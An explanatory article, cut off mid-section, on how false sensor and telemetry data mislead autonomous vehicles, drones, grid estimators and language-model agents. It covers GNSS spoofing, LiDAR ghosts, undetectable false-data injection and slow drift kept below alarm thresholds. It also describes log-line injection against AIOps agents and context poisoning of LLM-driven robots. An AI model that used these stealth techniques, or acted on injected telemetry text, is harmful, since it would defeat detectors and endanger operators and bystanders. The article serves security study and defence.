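# Why autonomous systems and language-model planners can be misled by false sensor and telemetry data

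## What does an autonomous system act on, and where can that information be falsified?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, within limits that people set, based on a description of its surroundings. Examples include delivery drones, self-driving cars, controllers that open valves in a chemical plant, and software agents that repair a company's servers. These systems act on sensor readings and telemetry, which is data that a system reports about itself or its surroundings, such as positions, temperatures and error logs. Usually the system cannot verify this information. Spoofing means supplying false data that the receiver takes for genuine, and it can change what a system does without altering its decision-making software.

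### One reading on its way through a drone

A delivery drone hovers above a garden, about to drop a parcel. Wind has pushed it two metres east of the drop point. The drone's satellite navigation receiver (GNSS, the general name for systems such as GPS and Galileo) computes a position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. It then sends that position as a numerical message.

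The rest of the path is software. The autonomy stack is the chain from sensing to control. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), finds the same parts in cars, ground robots and drones: perception (what is around the vehicle), localization (where the vehicle is), prediction (where other things will move), planning and control. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, connects such parts through a shared message bus, where any module can read the data another publishes (PX4 documentation). Software that carries messages between a robot's components, like this bus, is called middleware. ROS 2, common on research robots, is another example.

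A module called the estimator combines the position message with data from the inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses acceleration and rotation. This combining is sensor fusion. Its product is the state estimate, the system's current best guess of its own position, motion and surroundings. The estimator also predicts what each sensor ought to report next. Suppose it predicts a position 1.6 metres east of the drop point and the receiver reports 2.0. The difference, 0.4 metres, is the residual. In the usual method, the Kalman filter, the estimator then moves its guess part of the way towards the report:

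new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

The gain in this simple case lies between 0 and 1, and a higher gain gives more weight to the sensor relative to the filter's own prediction. With a gain of 0.5, the new estimate is 1.8 metres east. Residuals of this size are ordinary noise, but a residual of fifty metres could set off an alarm if the designers built one in. An attack that keeps the residuals within the range of ordinary noise is called stealthy.

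The plan supplies a setpoint, here the drop point. A controller compares the setpoint with the state estimate and calculates a correction. In the PX4 software for multi-rotor drones, as its developers Grob and Bresciani describe it, position control passes a desired tilt to attitude control, which passes a desired rotation rate to rate control. A mixer then converts the result into a command for each motor, and the drone leans west.

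Most PX4 drivers for inertial sensors sample 1,000 times a second and publish 250 times a second, and Zhang and colleagues give a rate of 400 cycles a second for the low-level controllers. No person can check readings at that speed, and no module after the receiver observes the garden directly. If the message had given the drone's position as two metres *west* of the drop point, and the estimator had accepted it, the same correct arithmetic would have pushed the drone further east.

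### One log line on its way through a software agent

The website where customers order the drone's parcels can depend on a similar chain. Many companies now use agents built on language models to maintain such sites, a practice known as AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations). *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides the telemetry these agents use into logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load) and traces (records of one request's path through several services).

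Suppose a browser requests a nonexistent product from the shop. The server logs the error, and a monitoring tool stores the log line. When enough such errors accumulate, the tool raises an alert, which starts the agent. The agent queries the stored telemetry over several rounds, decides on a root cause and submits a repair. In some deployments an engineer carries out the repair; in others an agent does so itself, with direct command-line access to the machine. The log line corresponds to the satellite reading, the diagnosis to the state estimate, and the repair to the motor command. Unlike a position message, which holds only numbers, a log line can include text typed by a stranger.

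### How readings become text for a language model

The decision layer chooses the next action from a description of the situation. In most drones it consists of hand-written rules and planning algorithms. A language model can replace these because it turns ordinary sentences into commands. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes the basic method. The prompt lists the commands that the drone's software offers, and the model converts a request such as "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints, with no training for that task. One such system, TypeFly, gets an answer in under half a second by restricting the model to a small drone language. A controller running at 400 cycles a second completes 200 cycles in half a second, so the model leaves stabilizing the drone to the controllers below it. In *PEACE* (2026),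 the model writes one structured mission plan, other software translates each step into MAVLink, a common command format for drones, and a separate service checks every motion command before the drone carries it out. According to *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), developers also use models before and after the decision layer, to interpret images and spoken tasks and to write low-level control code.

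Such a model needs its readings in words, so software must convert them to text. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a security study of a simulated ROS 2 robot, describes how this is done. A LiDAR scanner uses laser light to measure 360 distances around the robot. A program groups these into eight sectors (front, front-right and so on), takes the shortest distance in each and uses it to describe the sector as clear or close. Another program inserts this description into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request. The model answers with a label such as "move forward", "turn left" or "stop", and ordinary code converts the label into a velocity.

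Converting the distances into labels loses much of the detail. If the sectors are equal, each covers 45 distances and only the shortest is used, so one false short distance could change the sentence. The labels also have no place for a residual or an error margin. Larger systems combine more kinds of information. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a ground robot whose planning runs on a nearby server, with the language model in the cloud. A prompt builder combines the scene description, the operator's task, the stored state from earlier planning cycles and the safety rules into one text for the language model.

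### The four points of entry

False data can enter these chains at the physical signal, the sensor's electronics, the link or middleware, or the stored record. An attacker needs very different things at each point.

The physical signal for the drone above the garden is the satellites' radio transmission. It is weak by the time it reaches the ground, and the civilian signals have a public format, so a transmitter within range can imitate them. A LiDAR is vulnerable in much the same way because it registers well-timed laser pulses as echoes. An attacker who forges the physical signal needs no password or access to the drone's software, but must be nearby and precise. Zhang and colleagues note that forged satellite signals have to match the genuine ones in frequency, phase and timing, and that even then the attacker can often steer the computed position only to within metres.

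A sensor can also receive the genuine signal intact and still produce a false reading. Many motion sensors contain tiny mechanical parts that vibrate when exposed to sound at the right pitch, and the circuit registers this vibration as acceleration or rotation. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt the circuit. Both methods need a source close to the sensor and carefully aimed at it, and shielding, mounting and background noise make them less reliable. A cruder method is to insert a device on the connection between a camera and the onboard computer to alter images before any software receives them. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a demonstration of this by other researchers, but note that it requires sustained physical access, which is harder to get with an aircraft than with a ground robot.

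An attacker on the link or in the middleware can forge messages without touching the sensor. Authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, would stop this. ROS 2 offers it, but Dorzhiev describes deployments without it as still the common configuration. There, any program that reaches the robot's internal network can publish a message that appears to come from the LiDAR. That program might be a compromised process on the robot, a malicious component installed alongside the legitimate ones, or one running on an insider's laptop. PX4's internal bus is harder to reach because it runs in the shared memory of the flight computer, so a forger would need code on that computer or control of one of its outside connections. The radio link between a robot and its server is open to anyone who can intercept and modify the traffic. Nagaraja and colleagues give the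 example of a forged status message reporting that an obstacle-avoidance manoeuvre succeeded when it had failed.

Manipulating stored records can require the least access and knowledge from an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues assume that the attacker of the shop's website has no account, no privileged access and no knowledge of which language model the agent uses. Earlier research on poisoned telemetry had assumed an attacker who already held high privileges inside the system. The attacker deliberately sends malformed requests, the server logs the errors along with part of what was sent, and the agent later retrieves those log lines as evidence about the fault. The attack requires a site with a public interface, an agent that relies on telemetry, and at least one kind of record that includes visitors' input. Because the log accurately records what the attacker sent and its format is valid,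 the checks that catch older forms of log tampering, such as forged or truncated entries, do not flag it.

Robots also store records such as maps, task histories, and notes from the last planning cycle. False data in these records can be reused in every later cycle, long after the attack has ended.

### What spoofing is and is not

Jamming blocks a signal, so data are lost rather than falsified. If the drone's satellite receiver is jammed, it reports no position, and the software can switch to a fallback such as holding still or landing. A spoofed receiver instead reports a false position that looks like any other. The distinction is less clear for radar, because an empty road also produces no echo. Zhang and colleagues list jamming among the ways to make a real obstacle disappear from a radar's output.

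Noise is the small random scatter in every measurement, and a fault is an unintended error. A fault can have the same effect as an attack. On 16 December 2024, at Amazon's test range in Oregon, a delivery drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings had caused the software to classify the drones as being on the ground, where it should switch off the motors.

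The accounts agree that the altitude reading was false but differ on the cause. The article blames rain and a software update that had made the sensors more sensitive to it. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces it from the board's record, mentions only an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The previous model also had two contact switches on its underside, and its software required two of three sensors to agree before registering a landing. People familiar with the matter told reporters that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that interpretation misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches.

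Nobody attacked those drones, but an attacker can choose the false value and when to introduce it, and can keep the error small enough to pass for noise.

Adversarial perturbations are patterns designed to exploit a weakness in a trained model, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a traffic sign. The camera records the sticker accurately, and the error arises in the perception software. In spoofing, by contrast, the sensor reading itself is false, so even perfect perception software would be working from false data. Attackers can combine the two, for example by injecting only a few fake LiDAR points, arranged so that a trained detector mistakes them for a vehicle.

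Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. State poisoning falsifies the description of the world without including an instruction, for example by reporting "front: close" when the way ahead is free. Dorzhiev uses "prompt injection" for both and "context poisoning" for the second. Reserving "prompt injection" for instructions is more helpful, because a filter that searches for commands will not detect a false distance. For either attack, experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system took the action the attacker wanted.

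Finally, an attacker can bypass the decision layer and take control of the actuators (the motors and other parts that act on the world). This is easy on an unprotected ROS 2 network, and Dorzhiev concedes that anyone who can publish a false scan there can also publish motor commands. The advantage of the false scan for the attacker is that the commands still come from the legitimate controller. A monitor that allows only movements approved by the language model will allow these, because the model did approve them. The logs will also be consistent, since they record an obstacle and then a robot turning away from it.

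## How can a sound planner be led to a harmful action?

A controller moves a vehicle until the state estimate matches the goal, regardless of the vehicle's true position. If the estimate is thirty metres off, even a perfectly working controller will leave the vehicle thirty metres from where it should be.

### A drone that drifts while its log shows it on station

Suppose an operator orders a drone to hover above a post. An attacker then shifts the satellite receiver's reported position east, starting at zero and adding half a metre each second. After one second, the receiver reports that the drone is 0.5 metres east of the post, so the autopilot flies it west to compensate. The offset keeps growing, so the autopilot keeps flying west.

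Let x be the drone's true position, in metres east of the post, and b the false shift. If the estimator follows the receiver, the estimate is x + b. The autopilot drives this estimate to zero, which means that

x ≈ −b

After 60 seconds, b is 30 metres and the drone is about 30 metres west of its post. The two distances differ slightly because the autopilot moves the drone only when there is some apparent error. If it flies the drone back at 1 metre per second for each metre of apparent error, that error settles at 0.5 metres, where the drone's westward speed equals the false eastward drift. At 60 seconds the drone is therefore 29.5 metres west of its post. The flight log stores the estimated position, so it places the drone half a metre east of the post, much as if it were holding position in a light breeze.

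Safety rules that use the same estimate also fail when it is wrong. A geofence that forbids flight more than 20 metres from the post would not trigger, because it checks the estimated distance, which is 0.5 metres.

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, report this effect from a field test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on an unmodified drone, about five feet long, hovering some 60 feet above the ground. When they moved the false position away from the hover point, the flight controller flew the drone in the opposite direction. In the final three trials, they made the drone's estimate of its height rise, and the drone dropped. The drone measured height only with an altimeter, but its estimator used the satellite reading of vertical speed to predict the next height, so a false speed still corrupted the estimate.

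Shepard and colleagues judged that a drone is easy to crash but difficult to control finely. The false position breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, and an attacker who wants to steer the drone has to close it again. That requires knowing the drone's true position in real time to within metres and having a model of how its controller will respond. Seven years later, in *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) steered four consumer drone models in chosen directions, in field experiments and simulations, with angular errors below 3 to 20 degrees depending on the model.

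A ship's conventional track-keeping system steers to bring the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the planned line, to zero. Ocean currents push ships sideways slowly and by amounts that nobody knows exactly in advance. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, shows that an attacker can therefore disguise a false drift as a current, and the ship will leave its planned line as it steers to correct for it.

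False data can lead a sound planner to a harmful action even without an attacker. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. The NTSB found that the ship's GPS antenna cable had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS unit had then switched to dead reckoning, extrapolating the position from compass heading and speed through the water while ignoring wind and current. For more than 31 hours the autopilot kept this extrapolated position on the planned track while the wind and sea carried the ship off it.

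According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they were almost identical and the alarm did not sound. The GPS unit also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read the flag.

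### Valid given the belief

In planning theory, a planner's *belief* is a probability for each possible state of the world. For each action, the planner multiplies the loss from that action in each state by the state's probability and adds the results. It then picks the action with the lowest total.

A drone carrying a parcel must decide whether to drop it or wait. Its planner assigns dropping a penalty of 0 over a lawn and 100 over a road, while waiting has a penalty of 2 wherever the drone is. The position estimate gives a 99% probability that the drone is over a lawn, so dropping has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1. This is less than 2, so the drone drops the parcel. If the position was false and the drone was above the road, the actual penalty is 100. The calculation was correct, and a better planner with the same belief would have made the same choice. A proof that the planner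 always picks the action with the lowest expected penalty would also remain true, because it concerns the choice of action given the belief.

### Why allowing for uncertainty does not help

Planners expect bad data, but they can still be misled because they allow for only certain kinds of error. Many keep a safety margin that grows with uncertainty, and the Kalman filter was designed for imperfect sensors. But the standard filter assumes noise that averages to zero, is independent from one reading to the next, and has a known spread.

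Suppose a stationary drone averages 100 independent position readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The average has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2 metres, so a planner that uses a margin of three standard deviations leaves 0.6 metres. If an attacker shifts every reading by 30 metres, the average is wrong by about 30 metres, but the margin is still 0.6 metres because the planner calculates it from the assumed noise level and the number of readings, not from their values. Taking more readings makes this worse, because the margin shrinks while the error stays at about 30 metres.

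Engineers also plan for failures, which are larger than noise but aren't deliberate. As Bhatti and Humphreys put it, "fraud is different from faults". Noh and colleagues found that some consumer drones hover without satellite guidance when they lose the signal, then return to satellite-guided flight once a signal is available. This is sensible between tall buildings, where signals come and go, but a drone can mistake a forged signal for the return of the real one. Noh and colleagues conclude that the designers of the recovery procedure had not considered spoofing. Ships carry a second satellite receiver in case the first breaks, but a forged signal affects both.

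Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference exact. Let A be the hypothesis that an attacker is falsifying the readings, T the hypothesis that they are genuine, and r a reading. Then

P(A | r) = P(r | A) P(A) / [P(r | A) P(A) + P(r | T) P(T)]

P(A) is the prior, the probability of an attack before the reading arrives. A planner whose model contains only noise has in effect set it to zero, which makes the numerator and the result zero for every reading. A reading that is 1,000 times more likely under attack than under normal operation would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. If the prior is zero, the same reading leaves the probability at zero, and the software has to attribute the reading to something its model does contain, such as wind, a current or an unusually large random error.

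Adding the missing hypothesis is necessary, then, but it may not be enough. In terms of odds, the same rule reads

P(A | r) / P(T | r) = [P(r | A) / P(r | T)] × [P(A) / P(T)]

If the reading is equally likely under both hypotheses, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change, so a prior of 1% stays at 1%. Even a thousand such readings leave the odds unchanged, provided each is equally likely under both hypotheses given the earlier readings. An attacker who can choose the readings will try to bring that ratio close to 1. How close the attacker can get depends on what else the system measures.

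A planner that always assigns a 1% probability to being under attack could still act on that suspicion. If flying on under attack would mean a loss of 1,000 and landing means a loss of 1, the expected loss from flying on is at least 10, so the planner should land. But its suspicion is the same on every flight, so it would land every time.

### From one false reading to a physical effect

In the examples so far, the false reading went straight to the controller. In a self-driving car it passes through several modules first, and each can weaken the error, stop it or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues built their survey around this problem, because fooling one component does not establish that the whole system will do harm. An attack that makes a fake object appear in a LiDAR detector's output for a tenth of a second has succeeded against the detector, but if the tracker then drops the object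 as a glitch, the attack does not affect how the car drives.

The System Error Propagation Graph traces how an attack can lead to a physical impact. Its nodes are attacks (such as forged laser pulses), errors inside the system (such as a false detection) and physical impacts (such as hard braking). Arrows connect the nodes, and an arrow can have several sources when two errors must occur together. Each node has attributes. Precision is how accurately the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably the error persists from one sensor frame to the next, and distance is how far from the vehicle the error appears. Each arrow sets a condition on these attributes, and an attack can cause a physical impact only if every condition along some path is met.

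General rules keep the graphs consistent. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity, though tracking can raise that to high because trackers are built to bridge short gaps. Where a system combines sensors, the error passes only if the attacked sensor dominates the combined result. Two experts drew each graph independently, then reconciled their versions. Because the ratings are coarse (low, medium, high) and the graphs contain no probabilities, readers can use them to identify where an attack is likely to fail but not to estimate how often it works.

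### The LiDAR ghost

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an attack that has appeared in several papers. The attacker forges laser echoes so that a car's LiDAR registers a nonexistent vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard.

In the direct attack, forged echoes produce a false detection, the detection remains after the system combines it with camera data, and the planner brakes for an object just in front of the car. The false object must appear close to the car, which makes it hard to fake. A real car a few metres away returns a dense cloud of points, while the attacker can forge only a limited number of them within a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false echoes harder to match. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faking an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

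The other route requires a ghost at medium range that moves and persists over many frames. The tracker links the detections into one object and assigns it a velocity. The prediction module then predicts the object's path, and if that path crosses the car's, the planner brakes.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the ghost appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane, apparently travelling at 10 metres per second and drifting towards the car's lane at 1 metre per second. If the lane centres are 3.5 metres apart, the ghost will be in the car's lane after 3.5 seconds. By then the gap will have shrunk by 35 metres, to 5 metres. The prediction module's forecast therefore puts an object close ahead, where the attacker could not forge one, and the car brakes even though no false echo came from that position.

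Zhang and colleagues rate this route as the more feasible of the two and consider its requirements achievable with existing spoofing techniques. The attacker doesn't need to place the ghost close to the vehicle, but must place it precisely and continuously, because an erratic ghost has no stable velocity to extrapolate. The route also depends on the system giving the LiDAR more weight than the camera, which records an empty lane.

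### What stops an attack on the way, and what helps it

Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings from the graphs. Six describe obstacles that published attacks often pass over.

Attacks are less precise outside the laboratory because weather, lighting and sensor noise distort the forged signal, and the attacker rarely knows the victim's exact hardware, software or state. One published attack uses satellite spoofing to distort a car's LiDAR data, but its design relies on the victim's own LiDAR image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

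Continuity is also hard to achieve because filters and trackers are designed to remove short-lived errors. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that misleading a prediction module over six frames was much harder than misleading it for one. If frames were independent, an attack that works in 90% of single frames would work six times in a row only 53% of the time, and one that works in half of them would do so less than 2% of the time. Real frames are not independent, but anyone who judges an attack by its single-frame success rate can still greatly overestimate the danger.

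Distance affects attacks that hide real objects as well as those that create false ones. Nearby objects are harder to hide because they fill more of a camera image and return more laser points. One group hid an object from certain LiDARs at 5 metres, but the method worked less well as the object came closer, where a miss would be most dangerous.

Combining sensors is another obstacle to an attack, but it is poorly tested. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that combines sensors. It is not known whether combining sensors would have stopped the other 55.

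Research systems can also be simpler than real ones. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a stand-in for a real car's software. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects before it makes predictions, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Earlier attacks fooled a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that makes a parked car appear about to pull out could fail against Apollo, because the software might not predict the parked car's motion.

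Finally, some errors cause harm only in particular situations. A false position can steer a car off the road almost anywhere, but detecting another vehicle too late leads to a collision only at certain relative speeds. A false prediction matters only if the other vehicle is about to interact with the car. To exploit either of these last two errors, an attacker has to create the right situation or wait for it.

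The remaining two findings describe weaknesses that help an attacker. First, tracking and prediction amplify the error in the LiDAR case, turning a distant error into a near one. Second, many modules depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so an error in that estimate affects object detection, prediction and planning together. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added position errors of less than a metre to recorded driving data. In one case, the software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although the perception and tracking modules were working correctly.

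In a second experiment on the same recordings, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby object from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the original car and its history, and the new "motorcycle" did not yet have enough history for a prediction, so a vehicle in plain view had lost its predicted path. These experiments show that the errors can pass between modules, but not that a car would crash, since no vehicle was acting on the output. The researchers call for further tests in the real world.

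They checked the graphs in a pilot study with 15 specialists in autonomous-vehicle security. Each specialist reviewed the graph of an attack paper that they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, and 93% rated the correctness of the findings good or very good. Only 8 of the 15 (53%) approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The study is good evidence that the graphs represent the published attacks faithfully. It does not show whether those attacks would work on the road, and reviewers who know a paper well may share its assumptions.

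The survey covers only vehicles whose software consists of separate modules. It deliberately excludes end-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving commands, and systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The obstacles it describes may not apply to the excluded systems. For instance, a system without a tracker can't rely on one to reject a ghost that lasts a single frame.

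In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey that covers robots directed by language models, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that small errors grow as they pass repeatedly through perception, decision and action. They attribute this to modules rarely passing on how uncertain their outputs are, so a robot commits to an action when it should slow down or take another reading. The "clear" and "close" labels in Dorzhiev's simulated robot fit this account. Ma and colleagues add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. "Move forward" is harmless in front of an empty corridor but harmful at the top of a staircase, so checking the command alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

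## When can false data not be detected from the data alone?

A system that cannot verify where its readings come from can still check whether they are consistent with each other and with how the physical system behaves. These checks catch many faults and clumsy attacks, but they miss false readings that match what the sensors would report if the world were in a different possible state. Such readings can leave the estimated probability of an attack unchanged. Control theorists have worked out when an attacker can produce them.

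### Checking readings against each other

The best-known result concerns power grids. A control centre needs to know the grid's state, a list of n numbers such as the voltage angle at each node, but has to calculate it from m meter readings. The usual simplified model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown state and e the meters' small random errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers with one row per meter and one column per state variable. Each entry is the change in the row's meter reading when the column's variable rises by one unit. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

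When there are more meters than unknowns, random errors usually prevent any state from fitting all the readings exactly. The software therefore calculates the best-fitting state, x̂, and the residuals, z − Hx̂. It raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will tolerate.

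Three sensors measuring a single position are enough to show how this works. H is then a column of three ones, and if the sensors are equally precise, the best fit is their average. Suppose each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A threshold of 0.30 metres then gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. An attacker adds 5 metres to some of the readings:

| Sensors falsified | Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) | Length (m) |
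|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.00, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.14 |
| All three | 15.0, 15.1, 14.9 | 15.00 | 0.00, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Third only | 10.0, 10.1, 14.9 | 11.67 | −1.67, −1.57, 3.23 | 3.96 |
| First and second | 15.0, 15.1, 9.9 | 13.33 | 1.67, 1.77, −3.43 | 4.21 |

When the attacker falsifies only the third sensor, the alarm goes off and the false reading has the largest residual. A common fix is to discard the reading with the largest residual and repeat the test. That leaves 10.0 and 10.1, which agree, so the estimate returns to 10.05 metres.

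The alarm also goes off when the attacker falsifies two sensors, but now the genuine reading has the largest residual. The same repair discards it, leaving readings of 15.0 and 15.1 metres. These also agree, so the test passes with an estimate of 15.05 metres, which is less accurate than the estimate before the repair. The software has detected the attack but misidentified which sensors are false.

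When the attacker falsifies all three, the residuals are the same as with no attack.

### Why a matching shift leaves no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen on a grid with any number of meters. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c, a list of errors of any size. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fit formula is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more precise meters. With the false readings it gives

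(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ cancels HᵀWH. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the three-sensor example, c is 5 and Hc is 5 for each sensor. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would only produce more false alarms on genuine data. Hc is the change the meters would show if the grid's true state had moved by c, so the false readings describe a grid that could exist.

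The match can be approximate. If the attacker adds 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 metres to the three sensors, the readings become 15.0, 15.2 and 14.8. The residual's length rises to 0.28 metres, still below the threshold. In the longer journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) analyse attacks that use this tolerance.

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs a non-zero c for which Hc is zero at every other meter. Each of those other meters adds one equation that the n entries of c must satisfy, and a non-zero solution always exists if there are fewer than n equations. Controlling any m − n + 1 meters leaves only n − 1 equations, so the attacker can always construct an undetected attack. In the three-sensor example, this number is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, which is all of the sensors.

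For a standard test model with 300 nodes, 1,122 meters and about 300 state variables, the formula guarantees that an attack exists only if the attacker controls more than 800 meters. That guarantee holds even for the attacker's worst choice of meters. A well-chosen attack can use far fewer, since most entries in H are zero because each voltage angle affects only the meters near it. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found attacks that needed only 4 meters. Introducing a specific error into one chosen variable took 10 meters in most cases. When they picked 30% of the meters at random, an attack existed about 60% of the time in the 300-node model but only about 10% of the time in a 118-node model.

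### How many false sensors a system can correct

A majority vote among three position sensors can overrule one false sensor but not two. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) and *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) generalize this limit to systems that change over time and have different kinds of sensors. In their model, an attacker controls up to q of the p sensors and can make them report anything. The defender knows q but not which sensors are false.

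The limit on detection depends on whether the system is *observable*, meaning that its readings over several time steps are compatible with only one state. For example, the state of a vehicle moving at constant speed is its position and speed. A position sensor alone makes the vehicle observable, because two successive positions also reveal its speed. The vehicle is not observable with only a speed sensor, because the readings show how far it has travelled but not where it started.

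The defender can always recover the true state despite q false sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

To see why the number is 2q, suppose the condition fails. Then two different states, say "at the lawn" and "at the road", produce identical readings on all but 2q sensors. If q of those sensors report the lawn and the other q report the road, the vehicle could be at the road with the first group falsified, or at the lawn with the second group falsified. Both explanations require q falsified sensors and predict the same data, so no algorithm can choose between them.

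Now suppose the condition holds, and that two explanations each involve at most q false sensors. Together they involve at most 2q. The remaining sensors are genuine under both explanations, and those sensors alone determine the state, so both explanations must give the same state.

With three position sensors, the defender can correct one false sensor because any one sensor still gives the position after the other two are removed. With two, the defender can notice a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is false. No system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors, because removing twice as many sensors as were attacked would leave none.

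Fawzi and colleagues also prove that "almost all" systems can correct the best possible number of false sensors, which is the largest whole number below p/2, where p is the number of sensors. "Almost all" refers to systems whose numbers come from a continuous range, where an exact zero has probability zero. Models of real sensors often contain exact zeros, because a speed sensor, for example, does not respond to position. A vehicle with one position sensor and four speed sensors would be able to correct two false ones under the general result, but it can't correct even one, because removing the position sensor makes it unobservable. Extra sensors help only if they measure what the suspect ones measure. They must also be hard to falsify together, which is a separate problem for real vehicles.

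Fawzi and colleagues show that no controller can keep a system stable despite false sensors if the system's true state cannot be recovered from the sensor readings.

Finding the false sensors can also take too long. The ideal method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain the data, but no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. Fawzi and colleagues replace this search with an easier optimization that may correct fewer false sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada's algorithms, designed for small computers, ran about ten times faster in simulation than earlier methods.

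Both papers assume a known linear model, no measurement noise, and an attacker who controls the same set of sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set by arguing that taking over a new sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. Assuming no noise is a bigger simplification, because noise makes it impossible to recover the state exactly. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) extends the approach to noisy systems, and its guarantees depend on the same kind of condition.

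### Slow drift through a Kalman filter

The residual test for power grids compares readings taken at one moment. A Kalman filter compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, so a false position that jumps 30 metres produces a residual of about 30 metres. An attacker can avoid a large residual by moving the false position slowly.

Consider a buoy that is lying still. Its filter runs once a second and uses the last estimate as its prediction:

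new estimate = last estimate + K × residual

K is the gain, here a constant 0.2. The attacker adds a false shift that grows by b each second. If the average residual is r, the estimate moves by Kr in one step while the false position moves by b. The next average residual is therefore

r + b − Kr

As long as Kr is smaller than b, the false position pulls ahead of the estimate and the residual grows. A larger residual moves the estimate faster. The two settle at the same speed when Kr = b, which gives

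r = b/K

With b = 0.05 metres, the average residual is 0.25 metres. Suppose random noise gives the residuals a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an alarm goes off whenever one exceeds 3 metres in either direction. In 600 steps, the alarm goes off about 1.6 times without an attack (0.27% of readings) and about 2.1 times with one (0.36%). After 600 steps (ten minutes) of the attack, the false position is 30 metres from the buoy and the estimate is 29.8 metres from it.

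This drift is stealthy against the 3-metre alarm, but it shows up in the average residual. The average of 600 genuine residuals has a standard deviation of only 1/√600 = 0.04 metres, so an average of 0.25 metres would be very suspicious. Tests that accumulate residuals over time use this to detect small, persistent errors.

The attacker can respond by moving the estimate more slowly. At b = 0.005 metres, it takes 6,000 steps to move the estimate about 30 metres, and the average residual is 0.025 metres. This is less than two standard deviations from zero, because the average of 6,000 genuine residuals has a standard deviation of 0.013 metres. For a constant shift in independent, normally distributed residuals, no test is more powerful than one based on the average.

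False data introduced slowly can escape detection because the filter assumes that the buoy wanders. With this much noise, a gain of 0.2 is correct for a buoy that moves randomly by about 0.2 metres each second. Such a buoy typically ends up about 5 metres from its starting point after 600 seconds and about 15 metres away after 6,000 seconds. A 30-metre displacement is therefore very unlikely after 600 seconds but only somewhat unusual after 6,000.

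### How far the error can grow

Whether a stealthy error keeps growing depends on the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. Let A be the factor by which the plant multiplies a deviation in one step if nobody intervenes. If the attacker holds the average residual at r, the estimate's error follows

new error = A × old error + Kr

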